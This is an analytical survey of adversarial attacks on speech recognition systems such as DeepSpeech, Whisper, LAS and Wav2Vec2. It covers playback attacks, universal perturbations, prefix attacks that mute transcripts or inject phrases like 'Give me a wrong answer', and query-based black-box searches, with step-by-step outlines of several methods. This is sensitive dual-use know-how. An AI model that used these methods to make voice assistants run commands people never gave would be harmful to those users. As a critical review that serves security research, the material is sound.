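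Success also depended on the victim's phone. At 5 metres, the version with the discriminator worked almost every time on an iPhone 8, a Samsung S7 and an HTC phone, but only about 65% of the time on a Nexus 5X, the cheapest of the four. The less noticeable version, tested at 3 metres, succeeded about half the time on the Nexus. The less noticeable version was also more sensitive to background noise, and its success rate fell to about 60% at 50 dB, roughly the level of a conversation.

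Fifty volunteers first compared each attacked clip with its original, and later heard clips one at a time and judged whether each was an original.

| Clip | Heard no difference from the original | Judged to be an original |
|---|---|---|
| With the discriminator, music | 9.7% | 36.7% |
| With the discriminator, speech | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| Less noticeable version, music | 12.3% | 42.4% |
| Less noticeable version, speech | 9.7% | 39.4% |
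| Unaltered recording | not asked | 88.9% |

Most people could therefore hear the perturbation, particularly in speech. The paper's headline figure of "up to 99.5% imperception" refers only to whether listeners thought the words had changed. About nine in ten of those who heard a difference attributed it to poor equipment, such as a cheap loudspeaker. That might be enough for an attacker, since people are used to bad sound. But among the long-range version's speech clips that listeners found different, a fifth had noise loud enough to hide some of the words.

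Extra range also required more computing time. Generating a six-second example took five to seven hours on one GTX 1080 Ti, while Carlini and Wagner's digital attack took about an hour on the same card.

### Whether masking survives playback

A masking threshold offers another way to make the noise less audible. Szurley and Kolter combined their masking penalty on DeepSpeech with a simulator of rooms with different sizes and wall reflections. They also limited the audio to between 100 and 7,500 Hz. The abstract describes the attacks as robust "in multiple environments", but the paper's only playback tests took place in an anechoic chamber, so they covered the loudspeaker and microphone but not the echoes modelled by the simulator.

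The results are also hard to interpret. When one loudspeaker played the altered recording at 60 to 70 decibels, the word error rate against the target was 3.0 with greedy decoding and 4.0 with a language model. If the target was "open the door", the only phrase the paper names, a rate of 3.0 means nine word errors by the paper's formula. Even if 3.0 is a plain count of errors, three errors in a three-word phrase would be a failure.

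These numbers are unlikely to be percentages. In another test, Szurley and Kolter report an average error rate of 0.5 over four trials. Three of the trials were perfect, so the fourth must have had a rate of 2.0. That is too low for a percentage, because a single wrong word in "open the door" would give 33%.

That test used two loudspeakers ten centimetres apart, one for the original speech and one for the perturbation, with the microphone about 15 centimetres away. DeepSpeech produced the exact target in three of the four trials with the language model, and its average word error rate was 5 with greedy decoding. The language model may have corrected small mistakes because the target was ordinary English. Three successes at such a short distance are weak evidence that the attack would work in a living room. Szurley and Kolter expected the noise reduction and microphone arrays in home devices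 to weaken it severely.

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, found an unexpected benefit from masking. The experiment attacked Wav2Vec2, which uses attention rather than recurrence to relate different parts of the recording to each other, but whose output still works with the CTC loss.

Protopopov simulated more than 700 rooms and used all of them in every iteration. The rooms varied in shape and in the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and each contained a block representing a sofa. The attack also filtered the sound to imitate these devices and shifted it randomly in time. Whenever the recogniser output the target transcription in every simulated room, the attack increased λ, the weight of the masking penalty.

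A portable JBL loudspeaker played each example ten times to a laptop's built-in microphone. The table compares attacks with no masking (λ = 0) and moderate masking (λ = 0.15).

| Parts of the simulation | Exact transcripts, no masking / masking | Word error rate, no masking / masking | Hours to generate, no masking / masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% / 40% | 44% / 9% | 1.0 / 11.5 |
| No device filter | 0% / 20% | 45% / 20% | 1.4 / 8.2 |
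| No room echoes | 0% / 0% | 86% / 87% | 0.3 / 1.1 |
| No time shifts | 0% / 10% | 83% / 24% | 0.5 / 5.0 |

Protopopov had expected masking to make the attack less reliable, because it restricts the perturbation, but the complete attack went from no successes to four out of ten. However, the masked example was also optimised for more than eleven times as long. The unmasked example came from much earlier in the optimisation, shortly after it first worked in the simulated rooms. The extra iterations could have made the target transcription more reliable, regardless of the masking penalty's effect. Protopopov doesn't report an unmasked attack run for the same 11.5 hours, which would help show whether the improvement came from masking or from the extra time.

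Earlier results suggest the opposite. Qin and colleagues found that adding masking lowered the success rate from about 63% to 50% in simulated rooms. Ettenhofer and colleagues found that masking improved both the SNR and the results of a listening study, but increased the word error rate.

Protopopov's perturbations were still audible as noise. Protopopov planned to raise λ to 1, but the number of iterations needed grew so quickly that the optimisation stopped far short. By then, 10,000 iterations had taken just over two days. The paper doesn't report the target phrase or the distance between loudspeaker and laptop, so its 40% can't be compared directly with the DeepSpeech results.

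### Longer phrases

Most playback tests have used short commands. Chen and colleagues used targets ranging from "restart" to the 34-character "clear all appointments on calendar", which is longer than any that Yakura and Sakuma tested. But they limited the target to one character for every five frames, or ten characters a second at 50 frames a second. That is fewer than the 14.1 characters a second that Amodei and colleagues counted in ordinary speech. At this limit, a 34-character command needs a recording of at least 3.4 seconds. When Chen and colleagues packed the characters more densely, both the success rate and the sound quality fell.

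Ettenhofer and colleagues used complete sentences of up to nine words as targets in attacks on a SpeechBrain recogniser with recurrent layers. They attacked 50 LibriSpeech clips and played the results in a small office at distances of 0.5, 2 and 3 metres. Word error rate rose with masking, so combining a long target, reliable playback and a quiet perturbation remained an open problem. Carlini and Wagner's digital attack could fit 50 characters into each second of audio, far more than any playback attack described here.

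*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test in which 100 English utterances from three speakers were played through a loudspeaker and recorded indoors on smartphones facing it. The word error rate was 7.45% for the unaltered speech and 78.23% for the attacked speech. Both were played through the same equipment, so the loudspeaker and room were not the main cause of the errors. The attack only had to make the transcript wrong, which is easier than making the recogniser output a chosen command.

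## One perturbation for many recordings

The attacks described so far fit each perturbation to one recording. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour per example, and the faster weighted-sampling attack still needed about four minutes. Both are too slow for attacking live speech. The optimisation also needs the complete recording, and by the time a sentence is complete, the recogniser has already received it.

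A perturbation optimised for one recording rarely works on others. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2021) made five perturbations for a LAS recogniser, each optimised to produce an empty transcript for a single clip. When they added these to the clean LibriSpeech test clips, on average only 0.7% of the transcripts came out empty.

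A universal perturbation is a single signal that the attacker computes in advance and adds to whatever anyone says. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, built one for Mozilla's DeepSpeech. Their attack is white-box and untargeted. With C(x) as the transcript of a recording x, they looked for a perturbation δ that meets two conditions:

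max |δ_i| < ε
Pr[ CER( C(x), C(x + δ) ) > 0.5 ] ≥ p

Here CER is the character error rate, ε is the limit on the perturbation's peak amplitude in sample units, and p is the success rate the attacker wants. The probability is over the recordings the attacker expects to encounter.

The threshold of 0.5 excludes trivial successes. For example, "test sentence" has 13 characters, so the attack must cause at least seven edits, and a one-letter change to "test sentense" doesn't count. The reference is DeepSpeech's transcript of the unaltered clip rather than the speaker's words, so mistakes that DeepSpeech makes without the attack don't inflate the result.

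### Building the perturbation clip by clip

The method comes from an attack on image classifiers that goes through a set of pictures and pushes each one across the nearest boundary between two labels. A transcript has no single boundary to cross, because the network makes a separate choice in every frame. Neekhara and colleagues therefore pushed each clip away from its original transcript by raising the CTC loss:

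1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next training clip x. If the transcript of x + δ already has a CER above 0.5, skip the clip.
3. Otherwise, look for a small addition r that breaks this clip, by minimising c|r|² − CTC-loss(x + δ + r, C(x)). Each iteration moves every sample of r by a fixed step according to the sign of the gradient, and the search stops when the CER passes 0.5.
4. Add r to δ, and clip any sample that exceeds ε.
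5. After each pass through the training clips, measure the success rate on separate validation clips. Stop once it reaches p, and otherwise start another pass.

The term c|r|² keeps each addition small, which matters because an addition that causes transcription errors on one clip can remove those on an earlier clip. The algorithm may need several passes for the same reason. As the Houdini paper pointed out, raising the CTC loss doesn't guarantee a higher error rate, but the loop checks the transcript before it moves on.

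### Results on DeepSpeech and on a WaveNet recogniser

Neekhara and colleagues trained a perturbation of 150,000 samples, or about 9.4 seconds, on 5,000 clips from Common Voice. They cut it to fit shorter clips and padded it with zeros for longer ones. Common Voice then held 400,000 recordings totalling 582 hours, an average of 5.2 seconds each, so the perturbation probably covered most clips in full.

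They also tried the perturbations unchanged on a recogniser based on WaveNet, a convolutional network. The table gives the results on clips outside the training set.

| Cap ε | Mean relative loudness | DeepSpeech, success | DeepSpeech, mean CER | WaveNet, success | WaveNet, mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% | 0.64 | not reported | not reported |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 0.82 | 27.0% | 0.37 |
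| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 0.95 | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 1.11 | 42.1% | 0.47 |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 1.07 | 63.3% | 0.60 |

The perturbation that succeeded 89% of the time was about as loud as those in Carlini and Wagner's first-stage examples, which averaged −31 dB. At that volume, an attacker can therefore either make one prepared recording transcribe as a chosen phrase or garble the transcripts of most recordings. Raising the cap from 300 to 400 did not increase the success rate on DeepSpeech any further.

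The perturbation did almost as well on new clips as on the training clips, where the success rate at the smallest cap was 57.5%. It therefore exploits something about DeepSpeech rather than about particular sentences. It is less clear how many training clips are needed, because the paper's text gives a success rate of 80.47% for training on 1,000 clips, but its table gives the same figure for the main experiment with 5,000.

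Random noise with the same peak caused far fewer failures. Neekhara and colleagues plot this result but give no figures for the noise. For the universal perturbation at the smallest cap, they report a 65% success rate in the text but 56% to 57% in their table. The comparison with noise somewhat favours the universal perturbation because it matches peaks rather than power. Uniform noise spreads its samples evenly between −ε and ε, while a perturbation built from repeated clipped steps may have many samples at the limit. If every sample were at the limit, the perturbation would have three times the power of the noise, or 4.8 dB more.

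On WaveNet the success rate was 42% at −32 dB and 63% at −30 dB, so part of the effect carried over to a network with a different architecture. Because there is no random-noise comparison for WaveNet, we can't tell how many of these failures came from a weakness the two networks share and how many would have happened with random noise too.

Live speech adds a further difficulty. The algorithm always starts the perturbation at the first sample of the clip and adds it digitally, with no loudspeaker or room in between. The paper doesn't test what happens when the perturbation starts late.

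### From garbled text to a chosen phrase

An untargeted attack succeeds with any of many wrong transcripts, and the transcript can be different for every clip. A targeted universal perturbation has to make the recogniser output the same phrase for every clip and suppress everything else the speaker says. The attacker doesn't know which sounds a clip will contain or when they will occur, so the perturbation can't keep the sounds that resemble the target and silence the rest, as Carlini and Wagner thought their attack did.

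An exact match is demanding because DeepSpeech makes 500 choices in a ten-second recording, one for each frame. If a perturbation forced the right symbol in each frame with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, all 500 would be right in only 0.7% of recordings. The same perturbation would easily garble more than half the text.

Classifiers don't show this gap. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) reports success rates above 85.0% for targeted attacks and 83.1% for untargeted ones against convolutional networks that assign one label to a sound. Because these networks choose a single label, the attacker only has to raise one score above the rest.

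Making the perturbation louder than the speech is one way to control more of the transcript. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier universal attack designed to force a chosen phrase. The attack raised the character error rate to at least 0.5 for every clip on all five recognisers, including DeepSpeech 2. But the signal-to-noise ratio was −21.8 dB, so the perturbation had about 150 times the power of the speech. They did not count how often the chosen phrase appeared.

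Sun and colleagues also trained their perturbation towards a fixed phrase, but only because they found that this disrupts unfamiliar recognisers more reliably than raising the error does. It garbled every clip on DeepSpeech 2 and between 60% and 84% of clips on three commercial services. The perturbation had five times the power of the speech, and an automatic quality estimate rated the result 1.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, although they describe the audio quality as high. *AdvDDoS*, by Ge, Zhao and colleagues, introduced query-free universal attacks on commercial recognisers. In the same test, it garbled only 18% to 54% of clips on those services, with about ten times the power of the speech.

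### Three recognisers with the same encoder

Lu and colleagues compared LAS, RNN-T and CTC models to find out which kinds of recogniser a targeted universal perturbation can control. All the models used a Conformer encoder, which combines convolution with attention. The LAS and RNN-T models had an LSTM decoder. The CTC model had only a simple output layer, so unlike DeepSpeech it contained no recurrence.

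For each model and target phrase, they optimised a four-second perturbation to minimise the model's own loss, summed over the 281,241 clips in the LibriSpeech training set. They either mixed it into the start of the speech or placed it before the unaltered speech. They didn't try to hide it, and let it use the full range of a 16-bit recording. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the target on the 2,620 clean test clips, with the relative loudness in brackets.

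| Recogniser | Target | Added to the speech | Prepended |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | empty transcript | 99.4% (−7.7 dB) | 99.5% (−30.9 dB) |
| LAS | "thank you" | 98.7% (−0.6 dB) | 99.9% (−23.5 dB) |
| RNN-T | empty transcript | 14.7% (+6.0 dB) | 41.2% (−3.5 dB) |
| RNN-T | "thank you" | 1.9% (+6.0 dB) | 35.7% (−0.2 dB) |
| CTC | empty transcript | 3.3% (+6.0 dB) | 1.3% (−4.7 dB) |
| CTC | "thank you" | 0% (+6.0 dB) | 0% (−0.3 dB) |

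The perturbation almost never controlled the CTC model, even at +6 dB, where it peaks at twice the level of the speech. Adding four seconds of plain silence before the speech did not change the CTC model's word error rate of 3.6%, but it raised RNN-T's from 2.6% to 4.5% and LAS's from 4.9% to 11.9%.

Lu and colleagues attribute the weakness of LAS to its attention mechanism. A plot of the attention weights for one attacked clip shows the decoder focusing on the beginning, where the perturbation is. The decoder outputs the target, then the symbol that ends the transcript, and never transcribes the rest of the speech.

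RNN-T and CTC models process the recording frame by frame, so they can't skip the speech that continues after a four-second perturbation ends. When Lu and colleagues sorted the RNN-T results by length, the success of the added perturbation fell sharply for clips longer than four seconds. The prepended version worked about equally well at every length. Lu and colleagues suggest that the prepended perturbation leaves the RNN-T decoder in a bad state from which it doesn't recover. They attribute the CTC model's resistance to the fact that it chooses each symbol independently of the symbols it has already chosen.

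The explanation for CTC is incomplete, because attention in the encoder can carry information from the prefix into later frames even when the output layer treats every frame separately. Lu and colleagues also made the attack with added perturbations harder than necessary by using a perturbation too short to reach the end of many clips. Neekhara and colleagues' perturbation was longer than the average clip. Lu and colleagues don't report results for a longer perturbation, so their results don't show that CTC models resist added perturbations in general.

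Even on LAS, success depended on the phrase. A prepended perturbation produced "hello" on 99.8% of the clean test clips, "carpe diem" on 95.7% and "to be or not to be" on 66.9%. Extending the quotation to "that is the question" cut the success rate to 1.6%, and a 26-word sentence about Sisyphus never appeared. Limiting the loudness of the prepended perturbation to 2,000 sample units, or −18 dB, reduced its success rate at silencing the RNN-T model from 41.2% to 3.3%.

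Lu and colleagues then ran an untargeted attack like Neekhara and colleagues' on the same three models, and the order of vulnerability reversed. The attack raised the word error rate on the clean test clips to 76.0% for LAS, 87.5% for RNN-T and 106.1% for CTC, which had been the hardest model to steer towards a chosen transcript.

A transcript with a high error rate can still contain readable text. In one attacked clip, LAS correctly transcribed "himself", "better" and the closing words "anything else he said" from a 13-word sentence, but it added so many extra words that the word error rate was 123%. A success rate based on an error threshold, like the one used against DeepSpeech, can therefore include transcripts that reveal part of what the speaker said.

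### Prefixes that silence or steer Whisper

OpenAI's Whisper uses attention instead of recurrence, but like LAS it has a decoder that outputs text until it produces an end marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) found, for each of eight Whisper models, a 0.64-second prefix that makes the decoder produce this marker first. The prefixes left the transcript empty for 97.8% to 99.7% of LibriSpeech test clips. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used a louder, 5.12-second prefix to make Whisper translate French speech into English when it was set to transcribe. The output was in English for about 98% of clips.

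The attacker also doesn't have to line up a prefix with the speech, only play it before the speaker begins or during a pause. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) tested prefixes of one to three seconds on 13 current recognisers. On all of them, a prefix could add "Give me a wrong answer" before an otherwise mostly correct transcript, with success rates from 92% to 100%. They report replacing the whole transcript with a chosen sentence only for the eight models whose decoders can stop early, at rates from 84% to 99.6%.

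The other five were CTC models, which must produce an output for every frame of the speech that follows the prefix. Neither these five nor Lu and colleagues' CTC model were recurrent. A prefix might have more influence on DeepSpeech, because its recurrent layer carries its state from the prefix into the speech.

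## Black-box attacks that use the recogniser's scores

Most of the attacks described so far use gradients computed from the recogniser's weights. A score-based attacker instead submits a series of altered recordings and uses the scores returned for each to decide what to change next.

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) presented an early attack of this kind in *Did you hear that?*, using a genetic algorithm against a small convolutional network that recognises single words, such as "yes", "stop" and "left", in one-second clips. They chose this method because they saw no efficient way to compute gradients through the MFCC features. Carlini and Wagner published a way to do so the same month.

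A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidates by trial and error. In this attack, each candidate is the original clip with noise added to a random subset of its samples. The network returns a probability for every label, and the attack favours candidates for which the target label's probability is high. It mixes pairs of them to produce children, occasionally adds new noise to a child, and repeats the process with the children as the new population. The attack stops when the network outputs the target word or after 500 rounds, called generations.

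The noise affects only the lowest eight of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample changes by more than 255 units. For a recording that peaks at 10,000, this limit is a relative loudness of −32 dB, close to the average for Carlini and Wagner's first-stage examples.

Alzantot and colleagues took 50 clips of each of ten words and tried to turn every clip into each of the other nine words. They succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds on one graphics card. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) describes a rerun with 1,800 examples and the same limit of 500 generations. The network still gave the original label to 128 of these (7%). It mislabelled the other 93%, but not always as the target word.

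In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful examples. They chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time. The study has no results for unaltered clips, so some of the remaining errors may have come from unclear recordings rather than the attack.

### From a list of words to an open transcript

To fool the word classifier, the attacker only has to raise one label's probability above the others. With DeepSpeech, the perturbation has to produce every letter of the target phrase in the right order and nothing else. A five-second clip has more than 10³⁶⁵ possible alignments, and only a tiny fraction reduce to the target phrase.

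The length of a command matters much less when the network only has to choose a label for it, rather than spell it out. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) trained six networks to tell 11 spoken commands apart, ranging from "read email" to "ask capital one to make a credit card payment". A black-box attack turned one command into another with success rates between 89% and 94%, although the longest command had nine words.

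An open transcript also makes it harder to measure progress. At the start of an attack, the target phrase may have a CTC loss of 100, or a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A candidate with a loss of 90 makes the phrase 22,000 times more likely, and an attacker who can compute the loss sees a clear improvement. But the probability is still practically zero, and the transcript may not change.

### A genetic search on DeepSpeech

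Rohan Taori and three colleagues at Berkeley adapted the genetic algorithm to Mozilla's DeepSpeech in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*. They had the full model but used only its output scores. Their attack works as follows:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original recording.
2. Submit every candidate and compute its CTC loss for the target phrase. A candidate's score is minus this loss, so higher is better.
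3. Decode the best candidate. Stop if its transcript is the target or if the limit of 3,000 generations has passed.
4. If the transcript is more than two character edits from the target, keep the highest-scoring candidates and draw pairs of parents from them. Each child takes about half its samples from one parent and half from the other.
5. Add random noise to some of each child's samples, and return to step 2 with the children as the new population.
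6. If the transcript is two edits or fewer from the target, skip steps 4 and 5 and estimate gradients for the best candidate instead.

The attack chooses parents with probability proportional to the exponential of their scores, so better candidates are more likely to be chosen. If three candidates have losses of 20, 21 and 23, it chooses them with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

The attack is meant to maximise the correlation between the original and altered recordings, according to the paper's problem statement, but it scores candidates only by their CTC loss. It therefore doesn't favour a quieter candidate over a noisier one with the same loss.

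To make the noise less audible, Taori and colleagues passed it through a filter that keeps only frequencies above 7 kHz, where hearing is less sensitive. The recordings contain nothing above 8 kHz, so only the band between 7 and 8 kHz remains. However, the published pseudocode filters the noise first and then adds it only at randomly chosen samples, which spreads its energy across the whole spectrum again. If the attack changed 1% of the samples this way, about 87% of the added noise power would fall below 7 kHz.

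The share of samples that receive noise, called the mutation probability p, changes from one generation to the next:

p_new = α × p_old + β / |current best score − previous best score|

When the score barely changes, the fraction becomes large and p rises. The attack then makes more changes at once, which can help it escape a point where no small change improves the score. The paper doesn't give its values of α and β. The table uses α = 0.9, β = 0.0001 and a starting probability of 0.1% to show how the rule behaves for a five-second clip.

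| Generation | Change in the best score | New mutation probability | Samples changed in each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.095% | 76 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.186% | 148 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.267% | 214 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.245% | 196 |

If the score kept changing by 0.1, the probability would eventually reach 1%. With steady changes of 2.0, it would settle at 0.05%. If the score didn't change at all, the formula would divide by zero, so a working program needs a lower limit on the difference.

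### What an estimated gradient costs

Random noise becomes less useful as the transcript nears the target, because most letters are already right and a random change is more likely to spoil one of them than to fix a wrong one. The attack therefore switches to estimating gradients, a method that Taori and colleagues took from a paper on images by Bhagoji, He and colleagues, *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*.

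The estimate for one sample compares the loss before and after a small change:

slope at sample i ≈ (loss with sample i raised by d − loss without the change) / d

Suppose the loss is 5.00, and raising one sample by 10 units lowers it to 4.98. The estimated slope is −0.002 per unit, so the attack raises that sample.

Estimating each slope takes one query, and all the estimates share one more query for the unaltered candidate. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so estimating its gradient takes about 80,000 queries. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack computed the gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Estimating it from queries at each of the 5,000 iterations their attack allowed would take about 400 million queries.

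Taori and colleagues therefore estimated the slope at only 100 randomly chosen samples per generation, or 0.125% of a five-second clip. Even with no repeats, covering the whole clip would take 800 generations, and the early estimates would be out of date by then because the recording changes after every generation.

The total number of queries also depends on the population size, which the paper doesn't give. Each candidate takes one query per generation, so a population of 100 would need up to 300,000 queries over 3,000 generations. The gradient phase also needs about 100 queries per generation, since it tests 100 samples.

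At one query a second, 300,000 queries would take three and a half days. With five-second clips, the attacker would submit about 417 hours of audio to produce a single example. *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022) treats the query budget (the maximum number of queries) as an important constraint on such attacks. An attacker can run DeepSpeech on his own computer and query it as often as he likes, but someone else's service might charge for each query, and its operator might notice thousands of nearly identical recordings.

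### One exact match in three

The experiment used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, as Carlini and Wagner had done. Each clip had one target phrase of two different words, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. The attack produced the exact target for 22 clips within 1,000 generations and for 35 within 3,000. These results are for greedy decoding, so a beam search might not return the same phrases.

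After 3,000 generations, the transcripts averaged 2.3 character edits from their targets. If this average includes the 35 exact matches, the 65 failures averaged about 3.5 edits. The gradient phase begins only at two edits or fewer, so many failed attempts probably ended while the genetic algorithm was still running.

Taori and colleagues suggest that a few more generations could turn many near misses into successes. They also argue that people and recognisers tolerate typing errors, so a close transcript can still count. Their abstract gives a text similarity of 89.25%, calculated as

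1 − (edits between output and target) / (length of the original transcript)

The target's length is the natural divisor, because a three-letter error matters more in a short phrase than in a long one. Suppose the original transcript has 50 characters and the target is "hello world", which has 11. An output with three wrong letters scores 94% by the published formula, which divides by the original's length, but 73% if we divide by the target's length. Even an empty transcript would score 78% by the published formula.

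The published averages imply a typical divisor of about 21 characters. For a ten-character target, an average of 2.3 edits would give 77% similarity rather than 89%. Neither percentage shows whether a voice assistant would carry out the command.

The noise was also much stronger than in the white-box attack. The average correlation between the altered and original recordings was 94.6%, which corresponds to an SNR of about 9 dB if the noise is unrelated to the speech. In a table, Taori and colleagues compare this with 99.9% for Carlini and Wagner and 89% for Alzantot and colleagues. They label the 99.9% a cross-correlation, although Carlini and Wagner didn't define it that way. The 89% is the share of answers in which listeners chose the original word, not a correlation. Taori and colleagues report no listening test of their own.

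### SirenAttack: a swarm with help from gradients

Du and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is a candidate perturbation, and its movement combines its current direction with pulls towards the best position it has found and the best position any particle has found. Like a genetic algorithm, this method needs only a score for each candidate.

Du and colleagues used a white-box attack on DeepSpeech in SirenAttack, though it is sometimes grouped with black-box attacks on that recogniser. A swarm of 25 particles first searches for a perturbation with a low CTC loss. When the best loss stops improving much from one run of the swarm to the next, the attack switches to gradient descent using the model's weights.

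The experiments used 200 clips from Common Voice and VCTK, a collection of English speech in various accents, with Google voice commands averaging 4.74 words as targets. Every attack succeeded. The average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 18.7 dB on Common Voice and 16.5 dB on VCTK. Generating an example took 26 minutes on Common Voice and 32 on VCTK. Adding noise only where someone was speaking raised the SNR to 20.0 and 18.3 dB and shortened the times to 20 and 27 minutes.

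These targets are more than twice as long as the two-word phrases in the Berkeley experiment, and the noise is much weaker. But SirenAttack got these results by using more than black-box access, so its 100% success rate isn't evidence that a swarm can find a chosen phrase from scores alone.

Du and colleagues also report that their attack reached 100% success at iteration 79, while the gradient-only attack reached it at iteration 94. Iteration counts may understate the computation the swarm needs, because a single run can evaluate 25 particles 30 times, or 750 candidates.

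They tested the gradient-free swarm only on classifiers. On the same kind of single-word network that Alzantot and colleagues had attacked, it succeeded 95.25% of the time, with an SNR of 22.4 dB. The settings allowed up to 300 runs of the swarm, or at most 225,000 queries per example.

A listening study with 200 people used examples from this single-word attack and also included unaltered clips, which the earlier study lacked. Listeners identified the word in 93.5% of the original clips and 92% of the attacked ones, so the attack had little effect on which word people heard. However, 38.5% of participants described the attacked clips as "a little noisy" and another 10.5% as "noisy".

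### Choosing which samples to test

Testing 100 random samples wastes most of the queries if only a few samples matter. In *Towards query-efficient adversarial attacks against automatic speech recognition systems*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proposed the Selective Gradient Estimation Attack (SGEA), which uses the results of earlier iterations to choose a small batch of samples to change next. The attack needs DeepSpeech's output probabilities but not its weights.

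Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that, in tests on Common Voice and LibriSpeech, SGEA raised the success rate from 35% to 98% and used 66% fewer queries. The 35% matches the Berkeley result, so that attack was presumably the baseline. With a 66% reduction, an attack that previously needed 300,000 queries would still need about 100,000.

In *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack With Low Perturbation Against End-to-End Speech Recognition Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explained why the choice of samples matters so much. They examined the gradient of DeepSpeech's CTC loss for a two-second clip and three target phrases. The gradient was almost zero for most samples, and only about 5% of samples had a gradient of at least 80% of the maximum. If the same proportion held in other clips, a random draw of 100 samples would contain about five with gradients this large.

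Which samples are important also changes as the recording changes. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, SGEA's choices are therefore little better than random late in the attack. Their method, the Monte Carlo Gradient Sign Attack (MGSA), repeatedly searches for the important samples.

MGSA starts with all 32,000 samples of a two-second clip and splits them at random into eight groups. It estimates each group's importance by changing several of its samples together and measuring the effect on the loss. It then splits a promising group into eight again and continues until a group has no more than seven samples. When choosing the next group, it favours high scores but adds a bonus for groups it has rarely visited. Without this bonus, one misleading early measurement could permanently rule out a useful group.

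Changing several samples together takes fewer queries but can hide their individual effects. If raising one sample by a unit increases the loss by 3 and raising another decreases it by 3, raising both leaves the loss unchanged. After the tree search, MGSA therefore uses some extra queries on subsets of the chosen samples to estimate which ones to raise and which to lower. The estimated direction is correct more than 80% of the time. The attack also keeps adjusting the samples it has changed most in earlier iterations.

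### The later attacks under a common limit

Wang, Zhang and colleagues took 100 recordings from each of the two datasets and cut them into two-second clips. The first set of targets consisted of short phrases such as "thank you" and "open the door". They allowed each attack 300,000 queries and counted it as a failure if it needed more.

MGSA succeeded on 98% of LibriSpeech clips and 99% of Common Voice clips, with 27% fewer queries on average than the best competing method. The Berkeley attack usually did not succeed within the limit, and neither did a swarm attack that Mun and colleagues designed for single-word commands. SGEA and a plain gradient-estimation attack worked, but their SNRs were below 18 dB.

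These reruns suggest that the genetic algorithm was the weak part of the Berkeley attack. Gradient estimation found the target phrases on its own but usually failed when combined with the genetic algorithm. In a separate test with only 50,000 queries, a version of MGSA that chose its samples at random succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 79% for the version that used the tree search. Taori and colleagues had concluded that combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, but they reported no tests of the separate parts.

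The comparison isn't entirely even. The clips were only two seconds long, so a full gradient would take 32,000 queries, compared with 80,000 for a five-second recording. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran the competing attacks themselves, and the results of such attacks depend heavily on their settings.

MGSA's examples had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals. Allowing for rounding, this corresponds to an SNR of roughly 15 to 20 dB, which means the noise had between 1% and 3% of the recording's power, compared with about 12% in the Berkeley examples. The paper also reports a 31% higher SNR than competing methods, but because decibels are logarithmic, the reduction in noise depends on the starting SNR. A 31% increase from 10 dB halves the noise power, while the same increase from 18 dB cuts it to a little over a quarter.

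| Attack on DeepSpeech | What the attacker uses | Queries | Targets | Exact matches | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Output scores | 3,000 generations, population size not given | Two random common words | 35% | Correlation 94.6% (SNR about 9 dB) |
| Du and colleagues, SirenAttack | Weights and gradients | No query limit, since the attacker has the model | 4.74 words on average | 100% | SNR 16.5 to 20.0 dB |
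| Wang, Zheng and colleagues, SGEA | Output probabilities | 66% fewer than its baseline | Two or three words in the later rerun | 98% in the original study | SNR below 18 dB in the later rerun |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, MGSA | Output scores | 27% fewer than the best competing method | Two or three words | 98% and 99% | Correlation 0.99 |

SGEA and MGSA largely fixed the Berkeley attack's low success rate and needed fewer queries. MGSA also added weaker noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then tried longer targets, including "ask capital one to make a credit card payment". Fitting that phrase's 45 characters into two seconds requires 22.5 characters a second, well above the normal speaking rate. MGSA needed more queries for longer targets, but the increase was smaller than for the competing attacks.

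Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the examples survive playback by adding random noise and shifting the start of the recording during optimisation. This made the examples more robust but required more queries, and the word error rate against the target was still high when they applied noise and a shift together.

Researchers still use estimated gradients against speech recognisers. *Decoding Deception* (2025) builds on Zeroth-Order Optimization, an earlier attack on image classifiers, to study both altered recordings and poisoned training data.

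### How much of the box is black

An attacker needs the probability of every symbol in every frame to compute the CTC loss for a target phrase. For a five-second clip, DeepSpeech produces 29 probabilities in each of 250 frames, or 7,250 numbers per query. A service that returns only its most likely transcripts with confidence values wouldn't be enough, because the target phrase is unlikely to be among those transcripts at the start of an attack.

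Taori and colleagues call their attack black-box, although it computes the loss from DeepSpeech's raw outputs. They acknowledge that a real attacker would usually receive only text from a voice service. *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for attackers who see only the transcribed text. In *KENKU*, Wu, Ma and colleagues describe most existing attacks as white-box or "gray-box" and point out that some attacks called black-box assume access to output probabilities.

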